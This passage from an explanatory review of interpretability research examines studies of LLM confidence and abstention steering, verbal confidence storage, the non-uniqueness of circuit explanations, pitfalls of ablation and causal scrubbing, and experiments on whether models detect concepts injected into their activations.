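#### Phase 4: an instructed threshold

In the last phase, the researchers asked each model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, and to abstain if the estimate fell below a threshold. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. As expected, models abstained more at higher thresholds. Adding Phase 1 confidence to the equation improved its predictions in every model, but by very different amounts:

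| Model | Pseudo-R², threshold only | Pseudo-R², threshold and confidence | Weight of confidence relative to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.241 | 1.80 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.111 | 0.207 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.092 | 0.128 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.342 | 0.368 | 0.66 |

A weight of 1 would mean that one extra point of confidence offsets one extra point of threshold. GPT-4o gave its confidence more weight than that, but it also had a strong bias towards abstaining. At 80% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about 46%, although under the instructions it should have answered at any threshold below 80%.

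Confidence improved the predictions least for Gemma, the only model that the researchers steered.

### How much of the steering result is true by construction?

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering changed abstention mainly by changing confidence. Their definition of the confidence shift makes this conclusion hard to avoid. They had Gemma output its most probable option every time, so it abstained whenever the probability of option 5 exceeded that of the best answer. In other words, it abstained whenever the margin was negative. The confidence shift is just the change in that margin:

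confidence shift = margin with steering − margin without steering

The shift and the original margin therefore determine whether Gemma abstained. Any intervention that changes abstention must change the margin, whether or not it also changes the model's estimate of being right.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose an intervention makes the model favour option 5 and does nothing else. It doubles that option's weight relative to the four answers, and the probabilities then adjust so that they still add up to 1:

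| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P(best answer) | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| P(the other three answers together) | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| P(abstain) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Margin | +0.15 | −0.08 |
| Best answer's share of the four answers | 53% | 53% |

The model now abstains, and the analysis would record a confidence shift of −0.23, even though the model favours the best answer over the other three exactly as much as before. A general tendency to abstain is closer to what Kumaran and colleagues call policy than to what they call confidence. The split between 67.1% and 26.2% therefore can't show how much of the effect comes from confidence and how much from policy.

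The same arithmetic affects another of their results. When steering raised the probability of the best answer, it tended to lower the probability of abstaining (correlation −0.89), which they took as a sign that steering moves confidence coherently from one to the other. But some negative correlation was likely anyway, because all the probabilities add up to 1.

The steering direction raises a similar problem. In the high-margin group, the average probability was 0.64 for the best answer and 0.12 for abstaining. In the low-margin group, these were 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma nearly abstained on many of those questions. A direction from nearly abstaining to clearly answering could represent confidence, a tendency to choose option 5, or both. Kumaran and colleagues chose this contrast because they argue that a steering direction should come from the setting in which it will be applied. Only the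 Phase 2 prompt involved a decision about abstaining.

The definitions did not guarantee that a direction based on 50 questions would work on 500 others, or that its effect would increase with the dose. The experiment gives good evidence that a direction in Gemma's middle layers controls whether the model answers or abstains on this task, but it remains uncertain whether "confidence" is the right label for that direction.

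#### What the other phases add

Phase 1 confidence avoids the problem because the researchers measured it before adding option 5. It still predicted abstention in all four models, so the link between confidence and abstention is not just arithmetic. But this evidence is correlational, and the causal evidence comes from a direction that mixes confidence with abstention.

The steering direction could be built from Phase 1 activations and applied in Phase 2, which would connect the two phases. The mediation analysis could also use the best answer's share of the total probability of the four answers, which did not change in the example above. Kumaran and colleagues made this adjustment when they compared confidence between Phases 1 and 2, but not in the mediation analysis.

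Phase 4 gives a reason to distrust the confidence shift in the steering experiment. GPT-4o's confidence, as measured in that phase, already reflected the threshold in the instructions. The researchers called it "post-decisional" and used Phase 1 confidence instead. The shift in the steering experiment also comes from a prompt with an option to abstain, so the same objection applies.

Kumaran and colleagues also conclude from Phase 4 that changing the threshold leaves a model's confidence essentially unchanged. Phase 1 confidence cannot support this conclusion because they measured it before the model saw any threshold, so each question has the same value at every threshold.

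The researchers also trained probes on Gemma's Phase 1 activations, at the last token before the answer, to predict whether it would abstain in Phase 2. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abstention gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answer (0.5 is chance). After they accounted for both measures of confidence, the activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, which complicates the label. Difficulty, topic and the ease of finding information explained almost none of this remaining predictive power. The researchers leave open what the extra information is. A steering direction from the same position could also carry that information.

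### The verbal confidence experiments

A model that rates its confidence might compute the rating when asked, or it might already have computed something like confidence while processing the answer. Kumaran and colleagues call these the "just-in-time" and "cached retrieval" hypotheses.

The prompt contains a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to choose one of the ten confidence labels. It ends with "Confidence:". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request. If changing those activations systematically raises or lowers the rating, the model must have computed something relevant to confidence before the request. If the model computes confidence only on request, the activations at the line break may hold information about the answer but should not hold a confidence signal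 that researchers can increase or decrease.

For most experiments, the control position is the token immediately after the line break. The table shows the main results for Gemma 3 27B:

| Intervention | At the line break | At the next token (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Raised or lowered ratings, most at layers 21–25 | No effect |
| Patching | Restored 24.3% of the lost confidence at layer 25 | −1.4% |
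| Ablation | Partly disrupted ratings, most at layer 25 | No effect |
| Swapping activations between questions | Moved ratings towards those of the other question, most at layer 26 | No such effect |
| Blocking attention from the final colon (shorter prompt) | Changed up to about 21% of ratings | Changed about 10% |

#### Steering and patching

To get a steering direction, the researchers averaged the activations for 25 questions that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. They tested the direction on 200 other questions, half rated high and half rated low. Steering also worked at the final colon, but in later layers (30–35), which is consistent with the line break storing information that the final position retrieves.

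In the patching experiment, they took questions on which Gemma had reported high confidence and replaced the answer with an average of other answers. Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations only at the line break, one layer at a time.

This recovered about a quarter of the lost confidence. Kumaran and colleagues expected only a partial recovery, because the corrupted answer still affected every other position, and they accept that other pathways may contribute. Patching the final colon in late layers restored nearly all the lost confidence, as a late patch at the last position would for any output.

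#### Ablation and swapping

The researchers ablated the line break by replacing its activations with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. Gemma's ratings changed only partly, so the line break contributes to the rating but is not its only source.

The swap experiment tests whether the line break carries confidence or only the content of the answer. The researchers ran one question with the line-break activations from another and compared four kinds of swap:

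| Question being rated | Source of the activations | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | High confidence | Control for using another question's activations |
| High confidence | Low confidence | Should lower the rating |
| Low confidence | Low confidence | Control for using another question's activations |
| Low confidence | High confidence | Should raise the rating |

They matched the two questions for length, and did the same for the two answers. Activations from a question with a different level of confidence shifted the rating in the predicted direction, by more than the disruption in the controls. This is good evidence that the line break carries more than the wording of a particular answer, but it could still carry something that is only correlated with confidence, such as how familiar the topic is.

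#### Attention blocking

Attention blocking tests the route between the line break and the final colon, which are more than a hundred tokens apart in the original prompt. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking its attention to the control token. But blocking its attention to the line break had no extra effect either.

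Kumaran and colleagues then wrote a much shorter prompt that asked for a single digit from 0 to 9. With this prompt, blocking the final colon's attention to the line break changed up to about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for the control. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer had a similar effect in earlier layers. They conclude that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon, and that in the long prompt it can also travel through the tokens in between.

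They also write that the blocking experiments rule out computation on request. The results do suggest that the model does not compute confidence at the final colon directly from the question and answer, but they are weaker evidence about the tokens between the answer and the colon, which include the request itself.

In one test with the long prompt, Kumaran and colleagues stopped every later token from attending to the answer, which changed 70% of the ratings. When they let only the line break attend to it, 40% of the ratings still changed, so other tokens were also getting useful information from the answer. They describe stored confidence as the dominant pathway, but not the only one.

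#### Checking for unnatural activations

Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether their interventions had pushed Gemma into states that ordinary text would not produce. They used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction (1 means exactly the same). At layer 25, activations at the line break typically had similarities of 0.998 to 1.000 between different questions. Activations steered with the smaller dose had a similarity of 0.999 to the originals, within this range. With the larger dose, the similarity was 0.992 to 0.994, below this range.

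The larger dose was therefore outside the typical range, although the researchers describe their interventions as staying within it. The control position provides a better argument against general disruption, because the larger dose moved activations there about as far without affecting the rating.

### What does the stored information represent?

A rating could simply reflect the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by predicting the ratings from six summaries of those probabilities, which together explained 10% of the variation. Adding the activations at the line break raised this by 38 percentage points. Interventions at the last token before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word, had no effect on the rating.

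They interpret this as evidence of "second-order" confidence, a term from neuroscience. First-order confidence comes directly from the signal that produced a decision, whereas second-order confidence involves a partly separate evaluation, so a person can choose an answer and then realise it is probably wrong. In their view, the line break holds the model's evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. A follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models use the same information to spot mistakes.

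There is strong evidence that the rating contains information beyond token probabilities, but it is much less clear whether that information concerns the quality of the answer. In the trivia experiment, Gemma's ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for average token probability. In the abstention experiment, the ratings did even worse, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models. They still helped predict abstention in all four, even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for Phase 1 confidence. Whatever the ratings measure is therefore related to the decision to answer, but only loosely to whether the answer is right.

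Other researchers have found a similar gap. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence ratings to a circuit that responds to the answer a model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The output of their accuracy probe had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model got each question right over repeated attempts. But the accuracy and confidence directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has good information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

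They asked the model, before it answered, how likely it was to solve a problem, so their experiment does not directly contradict the one on Gemma. The relationship between the directions for confidence and accuracy also depended on the prompt. When the model gave a rating and solved the problem in the same response, the two directions were largely opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63.

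Miao and Ungar also built their steering direction differently. Kumaran and colleagues compared different questions, and those that a model finds easy may differ from the others in topic or familiarity. Miao and Ungar ran the same question with 11 instructions meant to produce different levels of confidence, then compared the runs with high and low ratings. This keeps the question constant, but the direction may partly reflect the wording of the instructions, which Kumaran and colleagues' design controls for.

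### The scope of the evidence

The causal evidence on abstention comes from steering one model, Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues had it answer with a single digit and no written reasoning, so that any uncertainty would come from recalling facts and not from a chain of reasoning.

They also had to choose models and prompts that produced enough abstentions to study. They tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of questions, whereas the four they kept abstained on 27% to 82%. Leaving it out was reasonable, but it means their conclusion that confidence predicts abstention in every model applies only to models that abstained fairly often with this prompt.

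The threshold prompt that worked for GPT-4o did not work for Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They used the paraphrase that produced the most abstention. This is a sensible way to find a behaviour worth studying, but it also shows that the behaviour depends on how the prompt is worded, even when the meaning stays the same.

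Some evidence comes from outside factual recall. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.840 in simple visual tasks, such as deciding which of two circles is larger. The model abstained on 87.7% of trials, even though it would have been right on 91.2% of those.

The verbal confidence result has been tested more broadly. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main experiments with a rating from 0 to 100, on mathematics problems (BigMath), on multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU), and in the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B. The line break again affected ratings more than the control position did. However, steering had less effect in Qwen than in Gemma. On MMLU, the swap worked mainly in one direction, and some of its effects were not statistically significant.

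The clearest exception was Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Patching and swapping at the line break influenced its confidence rating, but ablating the line break had no more effect than ablating the control position, so the rating does not depend on the line break in this model. Probes could also read confidence from the written reasoning, especially near its end, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model can retrieve the information from the reasoning when the line break is unavailable. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left few low-confidence answers to study.

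Miao and Ungar, a separate group, partly replicated these findings. They built a confidence direction from mathematics problems and applied it unchanged to trivia questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average stated confidence ranged from 6.0% at the strongest negative dose to 76.5% at the strongest positive one. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it ranged only from 52.7% to 64.3%. Their results support the claim that researchers can steer stated confidence, but not the claim about where the model stores it, because they did not test the line break.

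In the verbal confidence paper, Kumaran and colleagues note that they kept the wording fixed within each type of prompt, so they do not know how small paraphrases would affect the results. They also acknowledge that they did not test instructions to respond "confidently" or "uncertainly", which might change the stored information or only the final rating, and that they have not identified the attention heads that carry the information from the line break to the final colon.

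The abstention paper presents its account as a description of what the model computes, not how the network carries it out. It leaves open why models weigh confidence so differently, and whether the account extends to models that reason at length before answering. In such models, uncertainty may build up over many steps, and it is not yet clear whether steering can be applied meaningfully when the model does not decide at a single point.

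## Why a clean causal effect may not identify the mechanism

Steering changed how often Gemma abstained, but the steering direction might represent confidence, a tendency to choose option 5, or both. Even a researcher who makes no claim beyond one task in one model can measure a causal effect correctly and still misdescribe the mechanism that produces it.

### Many explanations of one small network

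Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics to describe an explanation that is the only one to pass a given test.

They studied networks small enough to try a very large number of candidate explanations. In their main example, the network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, including these two:

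| A | B | Algorithm 1: "A or B" | Algorithm 1: "not both" | Algorithm 2: "B but not A" | Algorithm 2: "A but not B" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Algorithms 1 and 2 always give the same answers but reach them through different steps. Algorithm 1 outputs 1 if both of its intermediate results are 1, while Algorithm 2 outputs 1 if either of its intermediate results is 1.

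Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies for finding out what the network does:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that got every answer right. For each of these, they looked for logical operations that matched the activations of its neurons. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.
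- **Algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons whose activations could stand for the intermediate results. They scored each match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps that have the effect the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms achieved perfect scores in the same network, and there were 159 perfect matches between them.

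Going from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one matching set of neurons.

The counts are probably higher in these networks than they would be in language models, because the task is so simple. Apart from some added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so getting every answer right rules out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations, and a language model has to do far more than that with its components. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.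 They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would.

#### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation only needs to predict the model's behaviour or help someone control it. If two explanations do this equally well, it may not matter which one a researcher uses.

This seems right for some purposes. An engineer who wants to stop a model from making a certain error can use any explanation that identifies an effective intervention. But someone who says that the network computes "A or B" as an intermediate step is making a claim about the network itself, and an equally successful rival explanation is a reason to doubt that claim. The rival explanations may also imply different results for an intervention that nobody has tried.

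For those who do want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria. Researchers could require an explanation to account for all of the network's activations, and could justify leaving out a component by showing that it has no causal effect. In their experiments, choosing the explanation with the fewest components did not single one out.

### Circuits that change from run to run

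Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for a circuit several times and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* using ACDC, an algorithm that starts with all of a model's connections and repeatedly removes those that have little effect on the output.

Their task was to copy a sequence. After a prompt of the form A B C D … A B C, the model should output D. They made four sets of prompts that differed in how common their tokens were in the training data, plus a mixed control set. They ran the algorithm three times on each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

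The circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger, which might suggest that the model has special machinery for rare tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- They added the connections found only for one frequency range to circuits for the others. These connections improved performance across the board, so they were not specialised.
- They kept only the connections shared by most of the frequency ranges. This core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
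- They swapped activations between prompts with rare and common tokens. The activations were interchangeable.

They call the misleading differences "phantom specialization". Circuits also varied between runs on the same frequency range. Their explanation is that a model often has several connections that can do the same job, so the algorithm can remove any one as long as it keeps another. Small differences in the prompts then determine which one it keeps.

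This is more reassuring than the XOR result, where the same network was compatible with different algorithms, because the computation here seemed to stay the same even though the list of connections was unstable. But copying is a very simple task, and in other cases circuits may differ because the model uses several mechanisms for one task.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the circuit search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. They also warn that a common way of scoring circuits keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component, even those the algorithm had removed. This overstated accuracy by up to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 and hid the differences between circuits.

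### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A faithfulness of 87% sounds high, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how well other circuits would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests that provide a comparison. Three of them are strict:

| Test | Question | What a perfect circuit would do |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Does the circuit perform as well as the full model? | Each outscores the other on about half the prompts (between 40% and 60%) |
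| Independence | Does the rest of the model still have information about the task? | With the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's |
| Minimality | Does the circuit contain unnecessary connections? | Removing any of its connections matters more than removing a connection added at random |

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had built from a known program, so the correct circuit was known in advance. These did well, as they should. The other four came from trained models:

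| Circuit | Model | Strict tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Small transformer | Independence, minimality |
| Docstring (predicting a variable name in Python documentation) | Small transformer | Minimality |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | None |
| Greater-than (completing "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year) | GPT-2 small | None |

A failure is not always serious. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much, so a circuit that scored slightly lower on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass. For equivalence and independence, passing means only that the test did not detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a flawed circuit.

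The indirect object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are clearly not arbitrary. But the researchers could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit and 20% of those in the indirect object circuit with little loss of faithfulness, so a lot of what the circuits include is unnecessary.

One result raises doubts about ablation as a measure of importance. In both GPT-2 tasks, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out just the circuit. This happened when the replacement activations came from a similar prompt, but not when the researchers set activations to zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

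Bayat Makou and colleagues later cited these tests as evidence that many published circuits fail strict standards of sufficiency and necessity.

#### When a false hypothesis passes

Tests of a stated algorithm can also give the wrong verdict. Causal scrubbing swaps activations that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable and checks whether the model's average performance stays the same. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a model that should compute XOR but always outputs the first input. Someone wrongly supposes that it outputs the second. Under this hypothesis, the first input is irrelevant, so the test replaces it at random:

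| Input | Correct answer | Model's output | Error before swapping | Average error after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | | | **0.5** | **0.5** |

The swaps make the model worse on two inputs and better on the other two. The average does not change, so the false hypothesis passes with a perfect score. Looking at each input separately would have revealed the mistake.

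The same thing can happen with a model that, unlike this one, does better than guessing. For example, suppose a model adds up a list of numbers and always gets a total that is 2 too high. The last number is always 1 or −1. Under a hypothesis that leaves out this number, the average error stays at exactly 2, whereas random answers would have an error of 6. This kind of cancellation is most likely when a model performs poorly, because the swaps then have more room to improve some of its answers.

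### Compensation after an ablation

When a researcher ablates a component, later components receive different inputs, and some of them may change their output in a way that makes up for the loss:

measured effect = contribution removed − compensation by later components

Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to the logit difference and a later head contributes 0.5. When the researcher ablates the first head, the second head's contribution rises to 2.0. The logit difference falls by only 0.5, so the first head appears to contribute a quarter of what it normally does.

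In the indirect object circuit, ablating all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Someone relying on this ablation alone might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

Part of the compensation may come from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Transformers rescale the residual stream before passing it to later components. If an ablation removes a large contribution, rescaling can enlarge everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer.

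Researchers can check for compensation in two ways. The first is to ablate the component while holding all later components at their normal activations, which isolates its direct contribution. Comparing this result with that of an ordinary ablation shows how much the later components compensate. The second is to ablate several components together, as neuroscientists did when they silenced both sides of a mouse's motor-planning area. This works only if the group includes the backups, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of components.

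Compensation also affects searches for circuits. An algorithm that removes connections one at a time may discard one that the model normally uses because another can replace it. Bayat Makou and colleagues give this as one reason why the circuits they found varied.

### Unnatural activations and dormant pathways

An intervention can put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, and the model's response to that state may reveal little about how it usually works. Zeroing an activation, adding noise to it, or steering it strongly may produce such a state, which is why the verbal confidence study compared steered activations with normal ones.

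A subtler version of the problem can arise when a researcher patches only one direction within an activation. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers. The first depends on the prompt, but no later component uses it. The second is always 0 for these prompts, but later components would respond if it changed. Neither number is part of the mechanism that normally produces the answer.

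Now suppose the researcher patches along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers increase equally:

| Run | First number (unused) | Second number (used, but normally constant) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | −1 | 0 |
| Clean | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with the diagonal direction patched from the clean run | 0 | 1 |

The clean run is further along the diagonal than the corrupted run because its first number is higher. To match the clean run's position on the diagonal, the patch raises both of the corrupted run's numbers by 1. This gives the second number a value it never has on these prompts, and the output changes. The researcher may conclude that the diagonal direction carries the information the model uses, although the patch has activated a dormant pathway.

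Patching the whole activation would expose the error in this case. It would change the first number to 1 and leave the second at 0, so the output would stay the same. The researcher can also check whether the patched values occur on ordinary prompts.

Distributed alignment search uses an optimisation procedure to find directions that match the variables of a proposed algorithm. Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that intervening on such directions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied, among other things, that the method's explanations still predict the model's behaviour and allow people to manipulate it. Méloux and colleagues, who summarise the dispute, think it goes away once each side states what an explanation is for. The reply supports using the method for prediction and control, but it does not show that the model uses the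 same pathway when nobody intervenes.

### Labelling the effect: experiments on introspection

Sometimes an effect is real and repeatable, and the disagreement is mostly about what to call it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could report on their own internal states.

To get a direction for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added the concept direction to the residual stream, as in ordinary steering, to test whether the model would notice.

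A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's production models never reported an injected thought.

Lindsey describes this as a limited and unreliable form of introspective awareness. His definition requires a report to be accurate, to depend causally on the internal state it describes, and not to rely on the model reading its own output. The model must also represent internally that it is in that state, a requirement Lindsey did not test directly.

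#### Could the injection simply make the model say yes?

Adding a direction to the activations might raise the probability of "yes" regardless of the question. Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Studies of other models have had mixed results. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, attribute apparent success on a simple yes/no version of the task entirely to a shift that affects all yes/no questions. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, compared several kinds of question:

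| Question | Largest change in the probability of "yes" after an injection |
|---|---|
| Clear factual questions | Less than 0.2 percentage points |
| Ambiguous questions | 8.0 points |
| Confusing questions that the model often gets wrong | 25.8 points |
| Questions about an injection | 39.1 points |

The results rule out a general bias towards "yes". But in several conditions, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers to questions about an injection, so the injection may partly affect how the model handles uncertainty.

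Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used controls that more closely resemble the original question. They tested 821 concepts in two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they themselves had. At one layer where this did not happen, Qwen still reported feeling as though it had hands on 29% of trials, and agreed on 16.3% of trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it gave either of these answers. The effect does seem real at some layers, but a rate measured without these controls could considerably overstate it.

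Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested a related explanation in Gemma 3 27B, that some concepts happen to point in a direction that promotes "yes". If there were only one such direction, reversing an injection that causes a "yes" should not also cause a "yes". They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and steered from the first to the second, then from the second to the first. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times. This is good evidence against a single "yes" direction.

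#### Causal bypassing

Injecting "bread" makes the model more likely to talk about bread, so the model could name the right concept without having recognised anything about its own state. Researchers call this causal bypassing. The intervention causes an accurate report by a route that does not go through the state being reported on.

For this reason, correctly naming the concept is weak evidence of introspection. Lindsey considers detection more interesting because the model must also work out whether its internal state fits the rest of the context. But detection may be open to the same objection, since a model inclined to talk about bread could say "yes" because that lets it bring bread up.

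Lindsey tested this by telling Claude Opus 4.1 to talk about a concept of its choice if it did not detect a thought. The model could now mention bread whether or not it reported a thought, and its detection rate was 18%, close to the original 20%. With only 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 31%. Macar and colleagues gave two open-weight models a similar prompt, and another prompt that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. The models still detected injections at moderate rates and gave no false reports. These results make it unlikely that a bias towards mentioning the concept explains most of the detections.

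Lederman and Mahowald found further evidence that detecting an injection and naming its content are separate processes. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Stopping the injection before the model began to answer made little difference to detection, but for injections at later layers, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the models can detect something unusual without identifying it.

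#### Introspection or anomaly detection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that noticing something unusual is not enough to count as monitoring one's own states. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were changed" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two, they added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations.

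When the only choices were an injection or nothing unusual, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these prompts as injections. When manipulation through the text was added as a third option, Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

The experiment gives a good reason not to claim that these models detect injections in particular, but it is less clearly evidence against introspection. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. They also say that passing their test would not establish introspection. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation became too large would often be correct without representing the system's own state.

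Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that anomaly detection can also be introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspective if the report depends on the change, does not rely on the model's earlier output, and is not just a direct translation of the change into words. The disagreement is partly about how to define introspection, so no detection rate can settle it.

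Their experiment does deal with some of the earlier objections. They gave a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for that word's label, or "none" if nothing had been injected. They scored only the first token of the answer. A general bias towards "yes" would not favour the correct label, and neither would a tendency to talk about the injected concept, such as bread.

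| Model | Correct position when there was an injection (chance is 10%) | Correct "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and some of them combine very different results. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13.3% of the time. Zou and colleagues also kept only the 300 concepts that the models had located most accurately in earlier trials, so the rates would probably be lower for concepts in general.

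#### The components behind the reports

Singh and colleagues think progress will require evidence about the mechanism as well as better behavioural tests. Zou and colleagues looked for such evidence by patching attention heads. In each model, they found 32 "gate heads" that affect whether the model reports any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that affect which position it reports.

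To separate the two roles, they took the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' output from a run with an injection at another:

| Model | Reported the position from the gate heads' run | Reported the position from the router heads' run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 40.1% |

The reported position clearly followed the router heads. When Zou and colleagues instead restored the gate heads' normal output, the models reported fewer positions, even when the router heads still carried information about the position. These results are much better evidence about the heads' causal roles than a change in the detection rate would be.

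The experiment does not show that only these heads could play those roles. An optimisation procedure selected the gate heads, and they had more effect than random sets of the same size, but another set might have worked equally well. Macar and colleagues give a different account, in which features of MLP blocks produce the answer "no" by default, and other features that respond to the injection suppress them. The two accounts could be compatible, since one covers attention heads and the other MLP blocks.

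In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) studied a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to detect steering. Ablating heads hardly changed the detection rate, and they found no small group of heads that was necessary for detection. They take this as evidence against a localised circuit, but other heads may have compensated for the ablated ones. Training may also have given this model a different mechanism from the one in ordinary models.

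## Do findings hold across versions of the same task?

A correct description of how a model answers one set of prompts may not hold for another version of the same task. If the new prompts, for example, use a longer list or spell out numbers as words, but keep the question and the rule for answering it, the model may still answer correctly but compute the answer in a different way.

### Circuits for 32 versions of four tasks

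Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks: the indirect object task, recalling which object is in which box (entity binding), addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. They compared versions that differed in one respect. For example, one version of the indirect object task has three people instead of two, and another replaces the names with labels such as "Person X". They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out tasks a model could not do reliably.

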